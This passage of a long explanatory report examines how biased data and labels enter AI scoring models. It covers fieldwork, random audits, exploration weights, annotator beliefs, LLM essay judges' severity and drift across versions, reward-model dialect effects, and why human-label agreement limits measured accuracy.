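Choudhary (2026), a retired Indian police officer, worked with the Delhi police on a model that predicts crime hotspots from historical data and lets human experts add what they know. Expert input could fill gaps in the records. But if the experts are officers who think like the one Narayan met, their input could also directly add their beliefs to the predictions.

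Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) drew evidence from many more projects in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who build AI for purposes such as cancer detection and credit. They use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later in a project.

In one cascade, a team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. Once it was in use, wildlife patrollers said that the locations were wrong, and the team learned from them that most attacks weren't in the data. Testing the model on a held-back part of the data couldn't have revealed this, because the same kinds of attack were missing from both parts. Other interviewees described similar discoveries:

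| Project | What the team saw in its data | What people on the spot could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife conservation, US | One position an hour instead of one every five minutes | Field staff often forgot to reset an app |
| Medical recordings, India | Over a quarter of recordings too short to use | Doctors didn't want to spend that long and didn't know why it mattered |
| Community health, India | Poor records from a worker who used to keep good ones | Careful work earned the same 3,000 rupees a month |

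Of the 53 interviewees, 92% described at least one cascade. The researchers recruited people partly through personal contacts and relied on their accounts, so this figure isn't the failure rate of AI projects in general. They couldn't watch anyone at work because the pandemic limited them to phone and video calls. Many cascades also had nothing to do with human judgement, such as one caused by a traffic camera that moved in bad weather.

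Taking detailed notes during data collection also helps, because errors can be hard to correct later. One interviewee estimated that insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong 10 to 15% of the time, and saw no way to correct them. By contrast, a team that collected ocean data was able to trace a fault because its detailed field notes included a lunch break, and this saved a large part of the dataset.

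*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes material that never reaches a dataset. Women in the United Arab Emirates face social stigma for photographing their faces, so a collection of online photos will contain too few of them. Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War. In both cases, researchers can't tell from the remaining material how much is missing or why.

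Archivists deal with this by deciding what they want before they look at what is available. At the Hoover Archives in California, a mission statement lists the topics, a collection policy sets out where to search, and curators then judge each source and record their decisions. Jo and Gebru contrast this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes, so Reddit's users determined which pages it learned from according to their tastes.

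A firm that scores job interviews could borrow the practice of logging what it rejects. If it discards recordings with bad sound, it might find from the log that most came from applicants with cheap phones, which it couldn't learn from the remaining recordings. Jo and Gebru argue by analogy, though, and don't test whether a model trained on a curated collection is fairer.

### Labels for people the old process passed over

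Talking to patrollers can reveal that cases are missing, but it doesn't supply labels for them. To get those labels, a team has to choose some cases without relying on anyone's suspicion.

The simplest way to choose cases is a random audit. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications from the north of a city and 10,000 from the south. Staff distrust the south, so they check 1,000 applications from there and only 200 from the north. They find errors in 30% of the applications they check in each district, which is 300 in the south and 60 in the north. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct will rate the south as five times as risky. A model trained only on the checked applications will rate the districts equally, but it will predict errors in 30% of all applications.

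Now the office draws 400 applications from each district by lottery and checks those too. It finds errors in 20 from each district, or 5%. Both models were wrong, the first about the difference between districts and the second about the overall level. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the audit can rule out a fivefold gap but not a small one. The audit also subjects people whom nobody suspected of anything to an investigation.

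An audit can't help when the label depends on the decision itself. A lender, for example, has to accept some applicants it would normally reject, which researchers call exploration. If each applicant below the cutoff has a known chance $\pi$ of getting a loan anyway, the lender can make the sample represent everyone below the cutoff by giving each of these borrowers the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

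If a lender gives each of 2,000 applicants below the cutoff a 5% chance of a loan, about 100 get one, and each counts as 20 applicants. If 80 of them repay, the lender estimates that 1,600 of the 2,000 would have repaid, give or take about 160. At a loss of £1,000 per default, the 20 defaults make this estimate cost £20,000, minus the interest from the borrowers who repaid.

More elaborate methods adjust the odds as results come in, so that the lender concentrates its experiments on the kinds of applicant it knows least about. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, notes that some people consider deliberate randomisation unethical. The objection is stronger in medicine than in lending, where the applicants chosen get the loan they asked for, though it may still hurt them if they can't repay it.

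### When inconsistent decisions act as experiments

Some organisations have been running experiments by accident. Cowgill mathematically models a recruiter who is prejudiced but also inconsistent, perhaps because of the weather or a sports result. The recruiter sometimes interviews candidates whom prejudice would normally rule out, and an algorithm can then learn from those candidates' recorded results.

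The recruiter chooses between two types of candidate. Type 1 passes the interview more often, but the recruiter prefers Type 0. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the two types' chances of passing, $r$ the recruiter's reward for a candidate who passes, $b$ the extra satisfaction from choosing Type 0, and $\eta$ a random change of mood, which averages zero. The recruiter chooses Type 1 when

$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

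Suppose the chances of passing are 60% and 40%, the reward is 1 and the prejudice is worth 0.5. The mood then has to exceed 0.3 before the recruiter picks a Type 1 candidate. If moods follow a bell curve, the number of such choices in 10,000 depends on how much they vary:

| Typical size of the mood changes | Type 1 choices in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1,587 |
| 1 | 3,821 |

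A perfectly consistent recruiter leaves no evidence that Type 1 candidates are better. With moods of size 0.3, the firm has interview results for 1,587 Type 1 candidates, and about 60% of them passed, compared with 40% of Type 0 candidates. A model trained on these results will prefer Type 1, even though the recruiter chose Type 0 five times out of six. This happens because the recruiter's mood is unrelated to a candidate's ability, so the Type 1 candidates who were interviewed are typical of their group. If the recruiter had instead interviewed the Type 1 candidates who made a good impression, they would be better than the rest of their group, as in the selection theorems described earlier.

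Bias is harder to remove if the firm's records count everyone the recruiter passed over as a failure. With moods of size 0.3, only 9.5% of all Type 1 candidates would then count as successes (60% of the 15.9% who got an interview), compared with 33.7% of Type 0, and the model would reproduce the prejudice. In this example, the recruiter has to choose Type 1 more than 40% of the time before the model scores Type 1 higher. If Type 1 candidates passed four times as often as Type 0, 20% would be enough, but if they were only slightly better, the recruiter would have to choose almost at random.

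This fits Cowgill's general conclusions that a little inconsistency lets an algorithm correct the prejudices that cost a firm most, but that removing all bias requires conditions that real data are unlikely to meet. He adds that experts may produce worse training data if they are too consistent, and advises regulators to look for places with a lot of bias and little inconsistency.

That advice applies when a decision determines who gets a label, because inconsistent decisions can then add new cases to the data. Testing organisations try to make scorers consistent in a different situation, where every essay gets a mark anyway and an inconsistent marker adds random error but no new cases. Cowgill's paper is also theoretical. It cites earlier studies in which algorithms trained on historical decisions seemed less biased than people, but accidental experiments are only one possible explanation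 for those studies' results.

Audits, exploration and lucky accidents all depend on someone measuring the outcome correctly. If caseworkers are harsher on immigrants, a random audit gives the office a fair sample of cases, but the judgements are still biased. Collecting a larger number of biased labels can even make a model less fair, as Li and colleagues found in their census experiment. They also found that a team can end up helping the wrong group.

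For example, suppose a model matches the recorded labels for 90% of women and 80% of men. A method that collects extra data for the group with lower accuracy will collect more data on men. But if a fifth of the women's labels are wrong and the model has learned to copy all of those errors, it is right about only 70% of the women. The team would spend its budget on the group the model already served better.

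### Who does the scoring

A team can't avoid this by treating scorers as interchangeable, because scorers' beliefs affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), the study mentioned earlier, scorers with more racist beliefs were harsher on African American English and more lenient about anti-Black language. More conservative scorers showed the same pattern. The researchers also concluded that a popular toxicity detector's ratings reflected only some people's beliefs.

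Recruiting a panel that matches the population is common, but it can leave minorities with little influence over the labels. Suppose 13% of adults speak a dialect that others often misread as rude. If a team picks five adults at random for each post and keeps the majority's label, dialect speakers will be the majority for fewer than 2% of posts. For a question that depends on knowing the dialect, the team should recruit people who know it, whatever their share of the population.

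Even a panel with equal numbers from every group can share a prejudice. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, recruited 98 people, with 14 from each of seven ethnic categories and equal numbers of men and women. Each participant saw 14 portraits, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex, and rated the person pictured on traits such as warmth and competence. Participants also guessed the person's income on a slider from low to high.

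The scorers held stereotypes whatever their background, and these affected their guesses about income. The ethnicity of the scorer and of the person in the portrait also made a difference. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that recruiting a diverse panel may not be enough. They chose not to analyse which groups were biased against which, so their results can't be used to correct anyone's labels. With only four portraits for each combination, some of the differences may come from those particular faces.

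The best reply to this objection is that recruiting different scorers helps by bringing in knowledge that some people have and others lack. A panel is the wrong tool for finding a prejudice its members share, but a name test or a comparison with an outcome can find one.

### Interpreters of Chicago tweets

Social work researchers and computer scientists, among them Desmond Patton and William Frey, relied on this kind of knowledge in a long collaboration to detect tweets that might lead to gang violence in Chicago. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) describes how they began with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who posted over 27,000 tweets before her death in April 2014. They collected 10,000 tweets by her, to her or about her, and closely read 800 of them, from the day the police allegedly killed a friend of hers to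 about a week after her own death.

She wrote about friendship, grief and violence, often in language that outsiders couldn't follow. A message mourning a friend can look like a threat to someone who doesn't recognise the name or the slang. For *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), young consultants from similar environments explained the slang. The labelled tweets included 329 that expressed aggression, 734 that expressed loss and 3,873 others.

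Because so few of the tweets were aggressive, even a low rate of misreading could make many of the aggression labels wrong. If outsiders had mistaken 5% of the 3,873 other tweets for aggression, they would have added 194 false labels to the 329 correct ones, and more than a third of the tweets labelled aggressive would have been harmless.

*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) describes a more formal arrangement. Two social work students, trained in five stages, labelled each tweet, as did two Black or Latino residents of the neighbourhoods the tweets came from. The residents all had links to violence prevention programmes. An additional label settled disagreements between the students, and the residents checked the final result. The researchers ruled out crowd workers because they lacked the local context and because the tweets raised privacy concerns.

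Using both students and residents is a sensible precaution because the two groups are likely to make different mistakes. Students may miss what a phrase means, while residents may know the people involved or want to protect them.

### Two recent collections

People seem to go easier on their own group. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) asked 83 people from 15 countries which stereotypes they knew. Participants saw a nationality paired with an attribute and rated, from 1 to 5, how well known the association was in their region. They could then add new pairs for others to rate. The software favoured pairs about a participant's own country or its neighbours, and pairs with few ratings so far.

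| Kind of stereotype | Average rating, own country | Average rating, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.27 | 3.53 |
| Neutral | 4.20 | 3.57 |
| Negative | 3.51 | 3.43 |

People should know the stereotypes about their own country best, and they gave positive and neutral ones much higher ratings than outsiders did. For negative stereotypes, this gap nearly disappeared. Ivetta and colleagues suggest that people were defending their group or giving socially acceptable answers. A team that recruits insiders for their knowledge should also expect some loyalty to their group to affect their ratings.

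The project produced 4,789 associations for testing language models, not for training them. Current models did badly on them. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 means no bias, compared with 0.12 or less on four older collections. Telling models to remove the bias from their answers also worked less well than on the older tests.

Local participants probably found stereotypes that earlier tests had missed, but the score exaggerates the problem. The largest category is food and cooking, with pairs such as Chile and piscola, a Chilean drink. The test asks which country goes with an attribute and counts the expected country as biased, so a model may be marked as biased just for knowing where piscola comes from. Most of the pairs also had only one rating.

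The second collection, the Community Alignment Dataset, is much larger. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four AI answers. The scorers made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, and explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons.

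At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The researchers wanted to record how people's preferences differ, not to remove prejudice from their choices. A balanced panel is better suited to recording those differences than to answering a question that has a right answer.

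### Cost, burden and the fieldworker's own bias

Fieldwork is slow, and Jo and Gebru accept that collecting data to fit a stated purpose takes more money, time and expertise than downloading what is available. They propose that organisations pool resources through consortia, as libraries do. But they note that library consortia have produced bureaucracy and delay, and that technology companies may not want to share valuable data.

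Fieldwork doesn't have to cover the whole dataset, which is a better answer to the cost objection. A few weeks of interviews may reveal that call takers distrust some callers, and researchers can then measure the effect with a few hundred trusted labels. Good design can also increase what fieldwork produces per hour. An earlier Latin American project took about 8,535 hours and produced 13,134 attributes that other collections lacked, or 1.5 per hour. The one by Ivetta and colleagues took about 300 hours and produced 1,650, or 5.5 per hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the earlier project also trained teachers, and the first discoveries in any field are usually the easiest.

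Skipping fieldwork can waste more time and effort than doing it. Sambasivan and colleagues report cascades of data problems that took two or three years to appear and ended in abandoned projects. Their interviews don't include a matched set of projects that did the fieldwork first, so they can't show how often it would have been worth the effort.

Fieldworkers can also bring their own biases. They choose whom to talk to and which remarks to quote, and Narayan is openly critical of the police she studied. But the team can test what a remark suggests. The police could try blind rescoring on 500 recorded emergency calls, with new staff who don't hear the caller's address. If the original call takers had entered more assaults from poor areas as quarrels than the new staff did, Narayan's suspicion would be correct for those calls. As with essays, finding no difference would be ambiguous.

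The burden on communities is harder to address. Many of the teams that Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed got their data from nurses, farmers and patrollers, who collected it on top of their jobs for little or no extra pay. A few field workers made up data. One interviewee pointed out that a clinician entering data isn't paying attention to the patient.

Better pay helps, but it has to be the right kind, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many cases of one sort. Zhang and colleagues paid their scorers between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Most contributors to the Latin American collection got no wages but received benefits such as training, computing credits or travel costs. Explaining the purpose also helps. One Indian health project showed its field partners the quality of their data as they entered it, and the quality improved.

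Paying residents to explain what a tweet means doesn't settle what happens to the data afterwards, and their explanations also make their neighbours easier to monitor. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, a system that lets indigenous communities label their own archive material and decide who can see it. A scoring team could offer similar control, but a community can't easily withdraw its labels once a model has learned from them.

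Researchers who do fieldwork sometimes conclude that nobody should build the model. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that predictive policing isn't worth fixing and that police forces should abandon it. A team that sends researchers into the field should decide beforehand whether it would accept that conclusion.

### Evidence from trained models

Most of this evidence concerns data and labels. Very little of it comes from comparing a model trained with fieldwork to one trained without it.

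The clearest improvement in a trained model came from choosing better cases. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, such as religious and secular replies to someone who has suffered a loss. People differed widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their values matched only 41% of people's preferences. If all four answers are secular, a religious scorer can't show a preference for a religious one, however carefully the team recruited the scorers.

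On average, 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values, raised the share to 60%. The researchers then fine-tuned models to favour particular values, using either ordinary or varied answers. With ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original about half the time, no better than chance. With varied answers, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time.

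An AI model picked the preferred answers in these training experiments and also judged the results. The improvement therefore came from the answers the model had to choose from, and the experiments did not test the value of a diverse panel. The knee study described earlier gives some further support for choosing cases carefully, since networks trained on a more diverse set of patients accounted for more of the racial gap in pain.

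The evidence is weaker for scorers. *Annotators with Attitudes* and Haliburton and colleagues show that people's backgrounds or beliefs are linked to the labels they give. This makes it likely that a different panel would produce a different model, but not that the model would be better. The Chicago researchers had good reasons to use local interpreters, but they had ruled out crowd workers, so they had no crowd-trained model to compare with their own. The case for archive-style records and for observing how staff enter data is still mainly an argument from principle, supported by examples of errors that these methods found.

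The helpline firm from the last section could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. It would have 1,000 interview recordings rated twice, once by ordinary crowd workers and once by people used to hearing the applicants' accents. It would then train one model on each set of ratings and test both on the 200 recordings for which it knows whether real customers understood the explanation. If the models disagreed on 40 of those recordings, the better one would have to be right on at least 27 for the firm to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't luck.

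## Using AI models as scorers

Finding scorers who know an accent or dialect takes time, while a language model can mark thousands of essays without any recruitment. It can't get tired or dislike a pupil. But it learned from text that people wrote, and usually from people's ratings of its answers, so it may have picked up their prejudices. Teams use AI models to give scores directly, to suggest labels that people accept or correct, and as reward models that score another model's answers. None of these uses reliably removes bias, and each can add errors that the human scorers didn't make.

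### Severe and lenient models

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested language models the way testing organisations check human markers. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 American school essays. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times, and the audit collected 110,571 responses in total. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, though the only dated record of this is the author's own.

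The models differed most in severity. On average, the most lenient model scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest scored them 189 points below. On the American essays, two trained human scorers differed by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33%. Eleven models will naturally have a wider range than two people, but on a like-for-like measure, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large.

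A team that chose a model by its correlation with human marks would miss this. All twelve correlations on the Brazilian essays were between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change if a scorer takes the same number of points off everyone.

| Model | Average difference from human marks | Correlation | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
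| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The last column can be calculated from the others, because the square of the typical error equals the square of the average difference plus the square of the error left after correcting for that difference. For Sonnet 4.6, 243² is about 189² + 153². The strictest model had the largest error before this correction and the smallest after it, so severity alone is a poor reason to reject a model.

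The remaining errors are large, though. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a program that gave every essay the average mark would have a typical error of about 180. Even Sonnet 4.6, after correction, is only 15% better than that. The human marks may account for part of the error, because they came from websites that don't record who marked each essay. The American essays allow a better comparison, because two trained people marked each one. On three of the four sets, the second person matched the first more closely than any model did.

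### Consistency, halo and the middle of the scale

Averaging repeated marks of the same essay doesn't correct a model that consistently marks too low. By a common standard, nine of the twelve models were consistent enough with one mark per essay, and the other three needed two. Further repeats only give a more precise estimate of the model's average mark, which may be 189 points too low.

Comparing the model with human marks helps more. Estimating each model's severity from 100 human-marked essays and correcting its scores by that amount reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points, averaged over the models. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model, Nova Lite, had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. The correction cut this to 10%, but the model then also wrongly passed 16%.

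One reason for the remaining errors is that some models give scores too close to the middle of the scale. On average, the models gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Random error in the human marks exaggerates this pattern, since some of the highest marks were partly due to luck. Sunkavalli therefore used one person's marks to sort the American essays by quality and the other person's to measure the models' errors. The pattern held on two sets of essays, disappeared on one and reversed on another. Where it holds, it disadvantages any group with many strong writers, as it does when human scorers stay near the middle of the scale.

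Scorers can also let their general impression of an essay affect its separate marks for grammar, argument and so on, which is known as the halo effect. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models showed this effect more than people, but it compared models' marks on the Brazilian essays with people's marks on the American ones. When both marked the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human scorers. Sunkavalli leaves open whether models show the effect more than people do. Asking for each mark separately roughly halved the effect in a test of six cheap models.

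### When the provider updates the model

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. One model became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

An update to the scoring model can therefore bias labels without any prejudice. If Sonnet 4.5 marks one school's essays and Sonnet 4.6 marks another's, the second school will score 133 points lower on average for equally good work, much as Northfield lost points to its strict scorer. Having both versions mark a fixed set of essays can reveal such a change. Twenty essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100.

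Providers have released newer models since the audit, so its figures for particular models will soon be out of date. The audit also can't show whether the models treated groups of pupils differently, because neither collection of essays includes information about the writers.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, researchers at the testing organisation ETS, asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, to mark 13,121 essays that students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. According to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, neither the model nor the human scorers knew the students' race. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.7 from the human scorers and 2.8 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower on average than the human scorers did (3.2 compared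 with 4.3), while the gap for white, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points.

The extra loss may arise because GPT-4o rarely gives high marks. People gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. Asian American students had the highest average, 0.6 points above the overall average. If GPT-4o had shrunk every difference between essays by a third, these students would have lost an extra 0.2 points even if it treated their writing like everyone else's. But the same shrinking should have produced different losses for white, Black and Hispanic students if their averages differed, and the reported losses were all about 0.9, though rounding could hide a small difference. Comparing students whose essays got the same human mark would be a better test, though random error in the human marks would affect that too.

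Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o the scoring guide but no marked examples. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave the same model one example for each mark and told it how common each mark was. On about 5,200 essays, its average for Asian and Pacific Islander students didn't differ significantly from the human average. The examples may have helped, but the two studies also used different essays. GPT-4o still gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s, so the averages could match even though the best writers in every group were marked too low.

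Earlier automated scorers sometimes erred in the other direction. FutureEd cites a 2012 study in which ETS's e-rater program tended to score English-test essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than people did, possibly because some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs. A team can't assume a new model will be biased against the same groups as the last one.

### Models that avoid awkward labels

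Training language models to give acceptable answers may affect how they label unpleasant material. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets that people had labelled. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral had the opposite fault, missing 5% of hateful tweets but flagging 60% of the others. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but the models labelled only 28 to 44% as opposed and too many as neutral.

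Kotte also tried telling the models to be fair and avoid harm, to act as a plain labelling function, or to reason before answering. None of these instructions fixed the errors across models and tasks. The models differ in several ways, so the study can't show which part of their training caused the errors, and larger models may behave differently.

Checking only totals can hide a model's errors. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of one set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human labels. But it had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. The total would still match if the wrongly flagged tweets came mostly from one group and the missed ones targeted that same group.

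### People who check AI suggestions

A common compromise is to let a model suggest each label and have a person accept or correct it. This removes the model's bias only if the person notices it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

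People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules of the task to recognise. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people left it unchanged. A biased essay mark probably resembles these harder cases, because nothing in the mark itself looks wrong.

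Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Rejecting less would probably have helped accuracy more with a better model and hurt it with a worse one.

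People who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate than people who liked it, although fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes to AI. Neither a bonus for the most accurate people nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

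Showing scorers a model's suggested marks makes agreement between them even less informative. Suppose a model marks an essay a point too low, and two people check the mark independently. Each notices and corrects the error 31% of the time. Both accept the wrong mark in 48% of cases (0.69²), and both correct it in 10% (0.31²). So when they agree, they are wrong about five times out of six, even if neither is prejudiced. A team can avoid this by having people mark some of the essays without seeing a suggestion.

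### How a reward model turns choices into scores

People who train a reward model usually don't give marks. They see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out as

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. A developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly.

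Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is in standard English and the other in African American English. Fair scorers would choose each one half the time, so the answers would get equal scores. If scorers choose the standard English version 73% of the time, that version scores one point higher.

The formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same question. Adding 5 points to every answer to one question doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward model's scores for different questions need not be comparable.

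### Dialect in reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a program to rewrite the questions and answers in the dialect they call African American Language. After the rewriting, the share of questions on which the models scored the preferred answer higher fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model scored a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN higher in the original text, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher in the dialect version.

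All 17 models also gave higher scores to the original texts than to versions that a program had rewritten in the dialect. But speakers of the dialect had judged the program's writing only moderately natural, so the models may have been giving lower scores to odd writing. On 2,365 pairs written entirely by people, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without a question, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are biased against it.

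Even when the question was in dialect, the models scored answers in standard English higher than answers in dialect. This could push a chatbot to answer everyone in standard English, but some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less if it used the dialect than if it used standard English.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models from three developers and found no consistent bias for or against dialect. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in dialect. On average, the answer scored higher after the standard version for problems about algorithms, and higher after the dialect version for problems about logic and planning. One developer's reward models gave higher scores after the standard version, but those built on a Llama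 model further trained to follow instructions gave higher scores after the dialect version. The differences between tasks were all small.

These reversals are evidence that reward models don't simply copy scorers who dislike the dialect, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Elle compared scores for differently worded questions, and the training method doesn't make such scores comparable. In a second test, which kept the question the same, the models scored single words found only in dialect texts higher than words found only in standard ones. But the words also differed in meaning ("Lil" and "Calculate", for example).

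Elle also tested whether language models can solve problems written in dialect, which matters because a model has to understand an essay to mark it fairly. Every family of models, including the recent GPT-5.5, did worse on the problems in dialect than on the same problems in standard English.

### What the scorers didn't put there

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it can inherit bias from that model as well as from its scorers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on the same choices can have different biases. They trained pairs of reward models on identical choices, starting one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They then had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

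The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before preference training. During training on about 77,000 choices, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 choices it mostly disappeared, but models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others.

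Recruiting better scorers therefore fixes only part of the problem. Reward models trained on the same choices from a broad panel, such as the one behind the Community Alignment Dataset, could still differ depending on which language model each started from. Christian and colleagues measured general values, not prejudice against a group, so their results don't show how much of any racial bias comes from the starting model.

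Elle's 2025 study found that seven older reward models differed in how closely they matched public opinion, but the groups whose opinions they matched best were largely the same. In American survey data, these were people from the South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of another group barely changed this. The models had different developers, so a bias they share could come from similar text, similar scorers or both.

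### Testing with one detail changed

AI scorers are much easier to test than people. A name test on people needs a different scorer for each copy of an essay, but a language model can mark both copies in separate sessions with no memory of the first.

In Sunkavalli's audit, repeated marks for the same Brazilian essay typically varied by about 43 points out of 1,000. The difference between two marks then has a typical random error of about 61 points, which falls to about 2 when averaged over 1,000 essays. A test of that size could detect a name effect as small as 4 points, if the effect is similar across essays. At the audit's average price per mark, the 2,000 marks would cost about $8. The team could repeat the test for every new version of the model. It could also change the school, the spelling or the dialect instead of the name.

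A name test shows only whether the name affects the mark. To check whether the mark is right, the team still needs human-marked essays, and more of them than it needs to correct a model's overall severity. Suppose the difference between the model's mark and a person's typically varies by one point from essay to essay. To detect an extra loss of 0.2 points for one group, like the one ETS found, the team would need about 200 human-marked essays from that group and 200 from everyone else. A random sample of 100 might include only a handful from a small group. Tests of dialect also need speakers of the dialect who can say whether the rewritten text sounds natural and still means the same thing.

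The human marks must also be fair, or adjusting the model to match them will give it the scorers' bias. For those 400 essays, the team therefore needs better evidence than ordinary marks, such as marks from people who know how the pupils write but can't see their names.

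## Testing the finished score

A team usually tests a scoring model by checking how often its scores match the human labels on cases kept out of training. If those labels are biased, the test counts some correct scores as errors. Suppose 50 of 100 essays from one group deserve a pass, but scorers wrongly fail 10 of those 50 and judge the other 90 essays correctly. A model that is always right would match 90 of the 100 labels, while one that copies the scorers would match all 100, so a team that relied on this test would choose the model that repeats the scorers' mistakes.

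Fairness tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the scorers judged a second group correctly, with 50 passes and 50 fails. The model that is always right passes 10 of the 60 essays labelled "fail" in the first group, a false positive rate of 17%, and none of the 50 in the second, so it seems to favour the group that the scorers marked down. The copy has a false positive rate of zero in both groups and looks perfectly fair. Comparing pass rates would reveal the problem here, since the copy passes 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, but only because the two groups are equally good.

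Li and colleagues also conclude from their experiments with census records and tweets that comparing models by their performance gaps on biased labels can lead a team to choose the wrong one. In a real example, after Amorim and colleagues cleaned their essay data, their model did worse when tested on ordinary marks but better when tested on expert ones.

### How much agreement is possible

Random error also lowers the measured accuracy of a good model. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates by how much. He treats each mark as the essay's true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of scorers would give. The reliability of the labels, $\rho$, is the share of their variation that comes from true scores. Even a model that predicts every true score perfectly correlates with the labels at only $\sqrt{\rho}$.

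Many datasets use the average of two scorers' marks as the label. If the two are equally consistent and their marks correlate at $r$, the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

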